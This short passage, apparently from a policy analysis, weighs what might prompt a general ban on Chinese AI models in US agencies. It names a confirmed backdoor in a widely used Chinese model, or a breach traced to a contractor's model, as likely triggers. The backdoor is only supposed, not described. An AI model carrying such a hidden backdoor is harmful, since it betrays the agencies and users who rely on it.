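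A confirmed backdoor in a widely used Chinese model would raise the odds of a general ban on agency use more than anything else. Officials already have the legal powers and Congress has a draft bill, so a ban could follow within weeks. A serious breach traced to a contractor's Chinese model might have the same effect, even if the cause turned out to be carelessly set permissions.
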